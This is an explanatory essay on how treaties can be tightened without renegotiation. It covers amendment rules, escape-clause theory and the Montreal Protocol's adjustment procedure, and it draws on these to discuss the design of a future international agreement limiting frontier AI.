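# How international agreements are tightened without renegotiation, and what this offers an AI treaty

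## Why treaties fall out of date and how they can be changed

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States use treaties to regulate trade, limit weapons and control pollution, and many treaties stay in force for decades. Negotiators write the text around what exists when they meet, such as certain classes of warship or certain chemicals. The text stays the same as new kinds of ships and chemicals are developed.

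Naval arms control between the world wars shows how quickly this can happen. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships. They also limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could own. The navies then competed in cruisers instead, and built many of them right up to the 10,000-ton limit. A conference in Geneva failed to close this gap in 1927. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed it for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy were not bound by the new cruiser limits.

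Negotiations of that kind reopen old bargains and can fail. Some later treaties therefore include a procedure for tightening their terms without a new negotiation. These procedures differ considerably in speed and in whether a reluctant state must accept the stricter terms. Their value is clearest when compared with the ordinary law, which applies when a treaty has no such procedure.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

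The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the ordinary law on treaties. A conference adopted it in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. China is a party. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, though the US government accepts many of its rules as customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe they are legally obliged to.

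A new treaty goes through several stages before it binds anyone. The negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption settles the wording, but even a state that voted for the text does not yet have to carry it out.

States then sign the treaty. They can agree that signature alone will bind them, but they usually sign important treaties subject to ratification, the formal act by which a state agrees to be bound. Ratification often needs a parliament's approval (in the United States, the votes of two thirds of the senators present). In the meantime, under Article 18, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

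The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty becomes legally binding. Drafters can choose any trigger, such as a date, a number of ratifications, or ratification by certain named states. If they choose none, Article 24 provides that the treaty enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. A state counts as a party only when it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, but a state can normally stop applying it by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

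The first international treaty on AI is still partway through these stages. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. By October 2026, according to the Dutch government's record of the convention, twenty states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention did not yet bind anyone, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*).

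### What happens when the parties amend a treaty

At all these stages, a state has only the treaty obligations it has accepted. Under Article 34 of the United Nations convention, a treaty creates no duties for states that are not party to it unless they consent. Articles 39 to 41 apply the same principle to changes to a treaty.

Under Article 39 the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and the rules for making a treaty apply to that agreement too. An amendment therefore needs its own adopted text, ratifications and entry into force, and every parliament that had a say over the original treaty may also have a say over the amendment.

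Article 40 covers amendments meant for all the parties to a multilateral treaty. Anyone proposing one must notify all the states that have consented to the treaty, and each has the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amendment does not bind a party that declines to accept it, and the old text continues to apply between that party and the others. Unless it expresses a different intention, a state that joins the treaty after the amendment has entered into force becomes a party to the new text, and also to the old text in its dealings with any party that has not accepted the amendment.

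Suppose a treaty limits each party to 100 units of a pollutant a year, and an amendment lowers the limit to 50. States A and B ratify the amendment, but State C does not. State D joins the treaty after the amendment has entered into force.

| Pair of states | Limit that each owes the other |
|---|---|
| A and B | 50 units |
| A and C, B and C | 100 units |
| A and D, B and D | 50 units |
| C and D | 100 units |

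A patchwork like this is tolerable for some subjects. Under an extradition treaty, for example, A could follow one procedure with B and another with C. But A can't keep a different pollution limit for each partner, because it has a single total for the year. It must keep to 50 units because it owes that to B and D, while C may lawfully emit 100, and A has no legal ground for complaint. The states that accept the stricter rule bear the burden of cutting emissions, and C gets cleaner air while keeping its old allowance. A's position is worse still where the parties are rivals and the restricted activity brings wealth or military power, because A has held itself back while its competitor remains free to continue.

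A can protect itself by refusing to ratify until C does, and drafters can build in the same protection by making the amendment's entry into force depend on ratification by particular states. This removes the risk of being bound without those states, but it also lets any one of them hold up the amendment for everyone else by not ratifying. The designers of an ordinary amendment must therefore choose between a low threshold, which brings the change into force sooner but for fewer states, and a high threshold, which may keep it from entering into force at all.

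Article 41 lets two or more parties modify a treaty between themselves alone if the treaty allows this. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids it, they may still do so, provided that the change does not interfere with the other parties' rights or duties and does not depart from a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. They normally have to tell the other parties first. A group that wants stricter rules can therefore adopt them without waiting for reluctant parties, much as the three naval powers did in 1930, but it cannot bind a state that does not agree, which may be the one whose conduct worries the group most.

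Almost all of these rules are defaults. Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and Article 39 contains a similar exception. Article 11 lists the ways a state can express its consent, and also allows any other means that the states agree on. A treaty can therefore include a clause under which later changes bind the parties without another round of ratification. This respects the legal rule of consent, since each state accepted the clause when it ratified the original treaty. But the clause is a much larger political commitment, because a parliament that approves the treaty is approving limits that nobody has written yet, and it may want to know how far they could go.

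### Where drafters put the parts that change

Drafters rarely attach a clause like that to a whole treaty. More often, they divide an agreement into layers, some easier to change than others. Lawyers call the whole structure a regime, meaning the treaties on a subject together with the bodies and decisions that develop around them.

The top layer is often a framework convention. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes this as a broad treaty that sets out founding principles and creates institutions for cooperation. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a standard example. Its parties agreed to protect the ozone layer, cooperate on research and meet regularly, but they did not commit to cutting any chemical by a specific amount.

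The next layer, the protocol, added figures. A protocol is a treaty under the framework that states ratify in its own right, and a state can usually belong to the framework without joining the protocol. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set the first international timetable for reducing ozone-depleting chemicals. Its annexes, the layer below its main articles, list the chemicals that the timetable covers. The lowest layer consists of decisions that the parties adopt at their regular meetings on matters such as budgets, reporting forms and exemptions.

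None of these labels has much legal force of its own. The United Nations convention counts a written agreement between states as a treaty "whatever its particular designation", and it treats annexes as part of the text. Moving a number from an article into an annex makes it easier to change only if the treaty also gives the annex a simpler amendment procedure. Similarly, a meeting of the parties can create new duties by decision only if the treaty gives it that power, although a decision can still matter by recording how all the parties read the existing words. A treaty's adaptability therefore depends less on its layout than on its clauses on voting, objection and entry into force.

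Still, there are good reasons to use lighter procedures for the lower layers. A technical list may need correcting every year or two, and a parliament that had to debate each correction would soon fall behind. Specialists can argue about a chemical or a test method without reopening the question of whether the treaty should exist. More states will also accept principles than numerical limits, so a framework lets negotiators bring in states that would refuse a specific cut today and keep them negotiating while the evidence builds up.

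The drawback is that states may sign the framework and agree to nothing further. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that governments should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He called for clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and for safeguards that keep pace with the technology. In Garekar's account, the convention is still only one option to explore. Such a convention could be valuable for its institutions alone, but the limits would probably have to be set in a protocol or an annex, and the framework would need a workable way to adopt and revise them.

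### The routes by which obligations change

States that want a stricter rule have five main routes to one.

- By amendment, the parties change the treaty's text, and the change normally binds only the states that ratify it.
- By binding vote, as in the Montreal Protocol's "adjustments" to its controls on chemicals already listed, a decision of the parties applies to every party without ratification.
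- By tacit acceptance, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object, and in some treaties a party that objects can opt out for itself alone.
- By agreed interpretation, the parties settle what the existing words mean, and Article 31 requires anyone interpreting the treaty to take that agreement into account.
- By repeated national pledges, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each party periodically writes a new commitment for itself, which is meant to go further than its last.

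These methods differ in what happens to a government that does nothing, as governments often do when an issue is difficult at home. An ordinary amendment leaves that government's old obligation in place, while tacit acceptance binds it to the new rule unless it objects. Under a binding vote, even a party that objected has to comply or leave the treaty. Agreed interpretation gives a reluctant party more protection, because the parties have to share the reading and it can stretch the existing words only so far. With national pledges, the timetable may be compulsory, but each government decides how much to promise.

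### Why AI raises the question

A limit written for today's AI systems could allow far more capable ones within a few years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that even a cap on training computation set below current practice would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would let developers get more from the same amount of computation. As of December 2026, no binding treaty caps the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, so the drafters of a first one could still choose any of the five routes. Diplomacy has so far produced looser arrangements. Garekar reported that more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration in September calling for binding international oversight of frontier models. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, at a summit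 that brought no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Talks had begun by November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, cited in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree common standards (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). Its proposed Manchester Compact covers human intervention when AI goes wrong, incident reporting, independent safety checks and safeguards against misuse, but other governments have yet to agree to it, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (EconoTimes, 2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) says Britain will need the support of the United States and China to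 establish global guardrails.

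## The theory of flexible agreements and escape clauses

Some treaties let a party suspend an obligation in a bad year. Others expire after a fixed term, and many contain neither provision. Political scientists have tried to explain these differences by the problems the negotiators faced. Most of their work concerns treaties that parties can loosen or reopen, particularly trade treaties, and less concerns treaties that parties can tighten. But a government thinking of joining either kind has the same worry that the treaty may be far more burdensome in ten years than it is today.

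### The rational design programme

The best-known work in this field is the rational design programme, a set of articles that the journal International Organization published in autumn 2001. Its organisers, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assumed that states design their institutions deliberately and for self-interested reasons. They used "institution" for any explicit international arrangement, from a two-country treaty to the United Nations, and compared institutions on five dimensions:

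- membership, meaning who may join
- scope, meaning which issues the arrangement covers
- centralisation, meaning how far a single body gathers information, settles disputes or enforces the rules
- control, meaning how the members take decisions and whether any of them has a veto
- flexibility, meaning how the rules cope with new circumstances

Flexibility can be adaptive or transformative. An escape clause is adaptive, because it lets one member deal with a shock while the rules stay the same for everyone else. Transformative flexibility changes the arrangement itself, for example through a clause that ends the agreement on a set date unless the parties negotiate a new one. Commodity agreements, which manage trade in goods such as coffee, typically run for five to seven years before the parties have to negotiate again.

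Koremenos and colleagues offered three conjectures about when states choose flexible rules. One is that states choose more flexibility when they are uncertain about the state of the world, such as how much oil lies under a disputed seabed. A state that fears bad surprises will be more willing to sign if it can adjust the deal later. Another is that states choose more flexibility when they disagree sharply about who should gain most. This conjecture draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who had argued that states bargain harder when they will have to live with the result for longer.

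The remaining conjecture was that flexibility falls as the number of parties grows. Each extra party slows renegotiation and gives one more government the chance to hold out for a larger share. For instance, commodity agreements with forty or so members come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the seven rich democracies of the G7. When renegotiation becomes too difficult, the parties may instead create a body with the power to adjust the terms. The Montreal Protocol does roughly this by having its parties vote on adjustments.

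A further conjecture, about control, is that uncertainty about the world should also make states want a veto, to protect themselves from decisions that turn out badly. The uncertainty that makes a treaty most in need of updating would then also make its parties most reluctant to let the others update it.

Eight studies in the same journal issue tested the conjectures on subjects that included aviation, prisoners of war and the enlargement of NATO. In the closing article, *Rational Design* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal reported that all five studies that looked at uncertainty about the world found more flexibility where that uncertainty was greater. Three of the four studies that looked at distribution supported the conjecture about it, as did the only study that looked at the number of parties. These are small numbers, and the contributors concentrated on whichever conjectures suited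 their cases, so the results show that the reasoning can fit real treaties but not how often it does.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whom the organisers had invited to comment, objected that a theory that explains only past choices is of limited use in making future ones. Once a treaty exists, it is also easy to think of an interest that would explain each of its clauses. Koremenos and colleagues replied that they had written their conjectures before the case studies began. One conjecture was that states would restrict membership where cheating was a serious problem, and all three studies that examined this found otherwise.

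That is a fair answer to the charge that the theory could explain anything. It doesn't answer Wendt's other complaint, that the designs states choose may not work, because the project deliberately left effectiveness aside. Koremenos and colleagues also accepted that they had treated uncertainty as a set of known outcomes with known probabilities. They thought flexible rules would probably help with surprises nobody had imagined, but they had not tested this. Duffield, in *The Limits of 'Rational Design'*, also found limitations in the project's scope, framework and use of evidence.

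### Treaties that expire so that the parties can learn

Koremenos explained more precisely why states use one kind of flexibility, the treaty with a fixed term. In the model from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states know that they will gain from cooperating but not how the gains will be divided. They learn this from experience with the agreement. The less they know at the start, the more they prefer a limited term, after which they can renegotiate with better information.

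Suppose two countries sign a treaty on a shared fishery worth 100 a year in total. One will get 80 a year and the other 20, but neither knows in advance which it will be. Under a permanent treaty, the luckier country collects 1,600 over twenty years and the other 400. If the treaty instead expires after five years and the countries then agree to share the gains equally, their totals are 1,150 and 850. The average is 1,000 in both cases, but the short first term narrows the gap between the outcomes. It therefore works like insurance, and a cautious government would accept some cost of renegotiation to get it.

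Without the expiry date, the luckier country in this example would have no reason to reopen the treaty. Once the old terms lapse, it must agree to new ones or lose all its gains.

Renegotiation is less attractive when outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the treaty, which Koremenos calls noise. If catches rise and fall with the weather, countries may learn little about the treaty from five poor seasons, and could pay for a second negotiation that is little better informed than the first. Renegotiation is also less attractive when it costs a lot.

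The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African exporters, whose production was growing fast, wanted room to expand. A limited term with renegotiation at the end let both sides sign. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also had an initial term of 25 years. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, but for its first thirty years the parties could change it only by unanimous consent, and after that any of them could press for renegotiation under majority rule. Koremenos and colleagues interpret those first thirty years as a period of learning.

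Koremenos then tested the argument on randomly selected treaties, which avoids picking convenient cases. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) covered economic, environmental, human rights and security agreements. Fixed terms were more common where uncertainty was greater and where states were more averse to risk, and less common where they were more burdensome to use. Koremenos later enlarged the sample to 234 agreements for *The Continent of International Law* (2016) and found that the typical agreement has a fixed term. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements have one, as do just over half of the environmental ones. This counts against the common view that states make their promises believable by binding themselves permanently.

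Fixed terms may also speed up the original negotiation, as Fearon's argument would suggest. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-lived. States may tend to choose short terms for easier topics, which could explain some of that gap. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) argues that states renegotiate treaties protecting foreign investors when they learn what those treaties commit them to in practice, for example because an investor has taken a government to arbitration.

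All these samples consist of agreements that states concluded, so they can't show how many failed negotiations a fixed term would have rescued. An expiry date also doesn't push the terms in any particular direction. The parties may agree to stricter limits, weaken the old ones, or let the treaty lapse.

### What an escape clause should cost

An escape clause lets a party respond to a sudden emergency more quickly than renegotiation would, by suspending an obligation for a time and then returning to it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, built a model of when such a clause makes an agreement last longer and when it makes the agreement worthless.

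In the model, two governments have agreed to keep their tariffs low. Each would gain by raising its own tariffs while the other complied, but if both raised them, both would be worse off than under the treaty. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the governments face it every year. The political pressure at home changes from year to year. For example, a sudden flood of cheap imports may lead an industry to demand protection. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much either will face later.

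Without an escape clause, the threat that holds the treaty together is that one violation will end it for good. Call the yearly benefit of the treaty P − N, where P is what a government gets when both comply and N is what it gets when neither does. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to next year compared with this year. The future of the treaty is then worth

δ(P − N) + δ²(P − N) + δ³(P − N) + … = δ(P − N) / (1 − δ).

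The treaty is safe only if this sum is larger than the most a government could gain by cheating. If the treaty is worth 10 a year and δ is 0.8, the sum is 40. Suppose that in an ordinary year a government would gain 4 by breaking the rules. It complies, because it would lose 40 by cheating. If a crisis raises the gain from breaking the rules to 60, the government breaks them and the treaty ends.

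An escape clause adds a third choice. The government may break the rules for a year, pay a price and return to the treaty. The table shows what it would do at different prices, treating the future of the treaty as worth 40 throughout. (In the full model that value also depends on the price, because a treaty that its members often escape is worth less to them.)

| Treaty | Ordinary year: breaking the rules gains 4 | Crisis year: breaking the rules gains 60 | Outcome |
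|---|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Complies | Breaks the treaty for good | Ends at the first crisis |
| Free escape | Escapes | Escapes | Survives, but restrains nobody |
| Escape at a price of 20 | Complies | Pays 20, then returns | Survives and restrains in most years |
| Escape at a price of 50 | Complies | Breaks the treaty for good | Ends at the first crisis |

The price has to be above 4, or governments will use the clause whenever it suits them, and below 60, the cost of complying in a crisis, or no government would ever use it. In this example the price must also be below 40, because the treaty's future is worth 40 to the government and it will not pay more than that to keep the treaty. Had the future been worth 100, the government would have complied even in the crisis, and a clause priced between 4 and 60 would only have made the crisis less costly for it.

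A well-chosen price also removes the need to judge whether an emergency is genuine. Governments have a motive to exaggerate, and outsiders can't measure the pressure on a minister. In the example, a government would lose 16 by paying 20 for an exemption worth 4, so its willingness to pay is evidence of a crisis. Rosendorff and Milner point out that no international police force has to collect the price. The government pays because it wants to stay in the treaty, and a central body only has to confirm to the other members that the government has paid.

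World trade rules give some support to the idea that how often countries use an escape clause depends on what they must give up to use it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) later absorbed, had an escape clause in Article XIX. A country that used it had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. It could usually give up less and get similar relief through antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at what the importing country considers an unfairly low price. Governments imposed 18 measures under Article XIX and more than 700 antidumping measures between 1987 and 1994, according to Bown (2002). Bown warned against reading the low use of the escape clause as a sign that governments were finding it easier to keep their promises.

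Members of GATT tried to correct this in the negotiations that created the WTO. They banned another easy substitute, the "voluntary" export limits that importing countries pressed exporters to accept, and they ruled out retaliation for the first three years of an escape. Treaty designers who set sensible conditions for one way of escaping an obligation therefore have to consider all the other ways too.

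Making an escape clause too hard to use is also risky. The European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept currencies within agreed bands, originally allowed governments to negotiate new rates, but such changes became harder to make as Europe moved towards a single currency. Rosendorff and Milner connect this growing rigidity with the departure of Britain and Italy in 1992.

Rosendorff and Milner's account of arms control is less convincing. Major agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed withdrawal after notice or ran for a fixed term, but had no clause for temporary suspension. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer domestic shocks in this field, since the public is less organised and the military often helps to shape the agreement. They didn't measure those shocks, and the lack of a suspension clause may have another explanation. In their model, cooperation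 resumes after an escape as if nothing had happened, but a country that suspends a missile limit for a year still has the extra missiles afterwards. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, two contributors to the 2001 project, made the related point that states will prefer rigid rules when each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what it promised.

Economic shocks can't fully explain escape clauses either. In a random sample of 149 agreements that Koremenos had assembled by 2000, 24 percent of human rights agreements had an escape clause, compared with 5.4 percent of economic agreements, which cover much more than trade.

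When a treaty becomes stricter, the price of using its escape clause has to rise too. Suppose the parties in the example tighten their limits until breaking them gains a government 25 in an ordinary year. An escape price of 20 would no longer deter anyone, and governments would use the clause every year. But raising the price will drive governments out unless the stricter treaty is also worth more to them.

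### Whether flexibility leads to deeper commitments

If escape clauses reassure governments, countries that can use them should be more willing to join a treaty and should promise more when they do. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this on the WTO. A country needs its own antidumping law before it can use the WTO's antidumping rules, so they compared countries with and without one. Those with a law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, and they accepted tighter legal ceilings on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

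Countries that join the WTO are also more likely to adopt antidumping laws, so a simple comparison could have been misleading. Kucik and Reinhardt modelled this reverse effect explicitly, and their three results still held. This makes their study the most direct evidence that an escape clause can encourage countries to join an agreement. The finding is a little surprising, because antidumping duties are the kind of easy exit that Rosendorff and Milner's model gives reason to distrust.

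Part of the explanation may be that tariffs measure openness incompletely. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, summarises the argument of flexibility's critics that apparently deeper concessions are partly a switch from tariffs to less visible barriers. A country could cut its ordinary tariffs and then use antidumping duties to protect the industries that complained.

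Kucik's own study of 330 trade agreements also casts doubt on the idea that a state designs a treaty to serve a single national interest. Firms that compete with imports want escape clauses, while exporters want rigid rules that keep foreign markets open to them. In 1998 Turkey signed agreements with Slovakia and Hungary that both abolished industrial tariffs within three years. The Slovak agreement restricted all the main forms of escape, but the Hungarian one restricted only two, which left the governments much freer. Hungary faced more competition from Turkish goods than Slovakia did and had a larger economy, so its firms had more reason to want an escape and its government had more power to obtain one. Across the 330 agreements, the balance between the two kinds of firm strongly predicted how flexible the rules were, so a clause that looks like prudent insurance may be there because one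 industry lobbied successfully for it.

Joining and complying are poor measures of success if the treaty requires little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states nearly always obey their treaties, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and colleagues replied that states may obey because they have promised only what they would have done anyway. They defined the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A country that emits 80 units of a pollutant and has no plans to emit more will comply with a limit of 100 without changing its behaviour. A limit of 40 would be deep, but would give the country a much stronger motive to cheat. On this view, a treaty that becomes stricter will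 usually need stronger enforcement, and good compliance with the early limits is weak evidence that states will obey the later ones.

Depth might also reduce a treaty's membership, though the evidence is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of GATT and the WTO, reports that earlier research on Koremenos's 2005 sample found that, if anything, agreements with greater legal depth started with more members. But that research measured legal depth by the range of issues covered, and a treaty can cover many issues while demanding little on each. The study also raises the possibility that the trade-off appears later, as a growing membership makes it harder for a treaty to promote cooperation. That would matter most for agreements designed to start modestly and tighten later, because the tightening has to happen after the reluctant states have joined.

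### Joining without knowing the later terms

An escape clause limits what a government can lose, while a power to tighten the treaty exposes it to burdens that others may impose later. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists several risks that treaty negotiators have to manage, including uncertainty about the eventual results of taking part and a drift towards terms that suit the most stubborn or cautious states.

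The prospect of tightening can keep a government out of a treaty that would probably benefit it. Suppose that a treaty is worth 40 to a government on present terms, but that there is a one in four chance of a later vote that makes it worth 200 less, leaving the government 160 worse off than if it had stayed out. The government would lose 10 on average by joining (three quarters of 40, less a quarter of 160), so it refuses.

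A veto would solve this government's problem, but if every party has one, the agreement can tighten only as fast as the most reluctant party allows. A right to leave is less obstructive. If the government could withdraw after an unwelcome vote and lose only 20 compared with never joining, it would gain 25 on average by joining, and it would sign. But the other parties would know it could leave as soon as it lost a vote, and they might settle for a weaker limit to keep it in.

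## The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

Governments that join the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) accept this kind of risk, because Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten the treaty's limits by binding vote. The treaty first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Both damage the ozone layer high in the atmosphere, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light.

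The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides the treaty's secretariat. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds of adjustment in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. In the first two, the parties turned a 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out.

### From expert assessment to binding limit

Article 6 of the protocol's original text, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Article 2(9) lets the parties make adjustments on the basis of these assessments but doesn't oblige them to follow the experts' recommendations.

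The secretariat must send proposed changes to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider them, which gives governments time to consult their industries and bargain. For the London meeting of June 1990, the secretariat circulated drafts in December 1989, and a working group met four times in the ten months before the meeting, according to Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*.

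At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus, which in treaty practice means that no party formally objects. They may vote only as a last resort. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary (the keeper of its official records), then notifies every party of the decision. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notice unless the parties have chosen another date. No government has to ratify it.

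For example, the parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The depositary sent the notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). The adjustments adopted on 9 November 2018 took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). In 1990 and 1997, the time from adoption to effect was between eight and nine months. Because of the two six-month periods, a new limit normally takes at least a year to go from proposal to legal force, and the London adjustments took about fifteen months.

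An amendment can take far longer than an adjustment to take effect. At their 1997 meeting in Montreal, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The amendment could not enter into force until twenty parties had ratified it, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997). *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that just 24 of the protocol's 170 parties had joined the amendment by September 1999. By then, an adjustment to the rules on CFCs and halons, adopted at the same meeting, had applied to all 170 for more than a year.

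### What the parties can adjust

The treaty limits each country's consumption and production of a group of chemicals. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. To account for the different amounts of damage the chemicals do, a country multiplies its tonnage of each one by a weight called the ozone-depleting potential and adds the results. If it uses 100 tonnes of a chemical with a weight of 1 and 50 tonnes of another with a weight of 0.6, its total for the group is 130. The limit applies to the total, so the country can use more of one chemical if it uses less of another.

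The parties can adjust the weights, the limits and the dates on which the limits apply. In 1995, for example, they lowered the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Under Article 2(10), however, they need an amendment to add a chemical to the list. They also need one to change the rest of the treaty, such as its rules on trade or voting.

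The 1987 text was less clear on this point. It referred to the ordinary amendment procedure, but added that a decision to list a new chemical would "become effective" once two thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. Gallagher took this to mean that the vote alone was enough. The parties deleted the sentence in the London Amendment of 1990, giving up any claim to a power over new chemicals similar to the one they had over listed chemicals. They used that existing power for the first time at the same meeting.

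This restriction gives a parliament a reasonable idea of what it is approving. The original list contained five CFCs and three halons. For a country that joined on those terms, adjustments could at most ban these eight chemicals, which it had already agreed to control.

It also means an adjustment does not always apply to every party. The parties added methyl bromide to the list in the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, which 99 countries had joined by September 1999. A party that had not joined the amendment had no limit on methyl bromide for an adjustment to tighten.

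### Who can block an adjustment

Although the parties aim for consensus, each will bargain based on what would happen in a vote. Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals. The consumption test protected the largest users, because a few countries that together consumed more than half of the total could block a proposal that every other party supported. Developing countries consumed much less, so they could block a proposal only if they gathered more than a third of the votes.

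The parties replaced this rule in UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990). The two-thirds requirement remains, but the consumption test has gone. Supporters must now include a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other parties that vote. (The developing countries in question are those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the original chemicals, which the treaty also allows ten extra years to comply.)

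Suppose 90 parties vote. Sixty are developing countries that account for 20 percent of consumption, and thirty are industrialised countries that account for 80 percent.

| Who supports the proposal | Votes | Share of consumption | 1987 rule | London rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 industrialised countries and 30 developing ones | 60 | 90% | Passes | Fails, because half of the developing countries is not a majority |
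| All 60 developing countries and 10 small industrialised ones | 70 | 25% | Fails | Fails, because only a third of the industrialised countries agree |
| Everyone except the three largest consumers | 87 | 45% | Fails | Passes |

The London rule therefore protects each group from the other, but it removes the protection the largest consumers had as individual states. Gallagher links the change to the parties' growing concern for developing countries. DeSombre adds that the change made it easier to act without the consent of some important states.

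The 1987 negotiators also made one of the planned cuts harder to cancel than to deepen. The 50 percent cut in CFCs would go ahead unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing at least two thirds of consumption, voted to cancel it, whereas the parties supporting a tighter limit had to represent at least half of consumption.

### How the CFC limits tightened

In 1987 scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying ozone but had no conclusive proof. Within weeks of the Protocol's signing, measurements over Antarctica revealed the deepest seasonal hole in the ozone layer so far. In 1988 an international panel linked CFCs and halons to the damage and found that ozone was disappearing faster than models had predicted. Gallagher reports that more than eighty governments agreed in principle in Helsinki in May 1989 to phase out CFCs by 2000 at the latest.

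The parties still had to agree on a binding timetable. According to Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wanted to end CFC use by 1997. The United States wanted another three years, and Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted a faster schedule. The parties settled on 2000 when they met in London in June 1990. But the adjustment, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), committed them to a 1992 review aimed at speeding up the cuts. The treaty allows any party to take stricter measures than it requires, and Canada and several European countries announced that they would stop by 1997.

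In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the end date forward to 1996, a year earlier than the European Community had proposed in 1990. The table gives the limits on an industrialised country's CFC consumption as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 text | After London (1990) | After Copenhagen (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
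| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A country that used 100 units in 1986 could have used a total of 625 units from 1992 to 1999 under the original text. The London adjustment reduced that to 445 and the Copenhagen adjustment to 250, not counting exemptions for uses the parties agree are essential. Industry had little time to adapt to the Copenhagen adjustment, because the limit fell to 25 percent of the 1986 level just over a year after the meeting.

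The London timetable was briefly looser than the original. It dropped the 20 percent cut due in July 1993, so it would have allowed more CFCs for the next eighteen months in return for much deeper cuts afterwards. The parties could make this trade because an adjustment can rewrite the whole schedule for a chemical.

The parties tightened the limits on halons in a similar way. In 1987 they agreed only to freeze halon use from 1992. In London they set an end date of 2000, and in Copenhagen they brought it forward to 1994.

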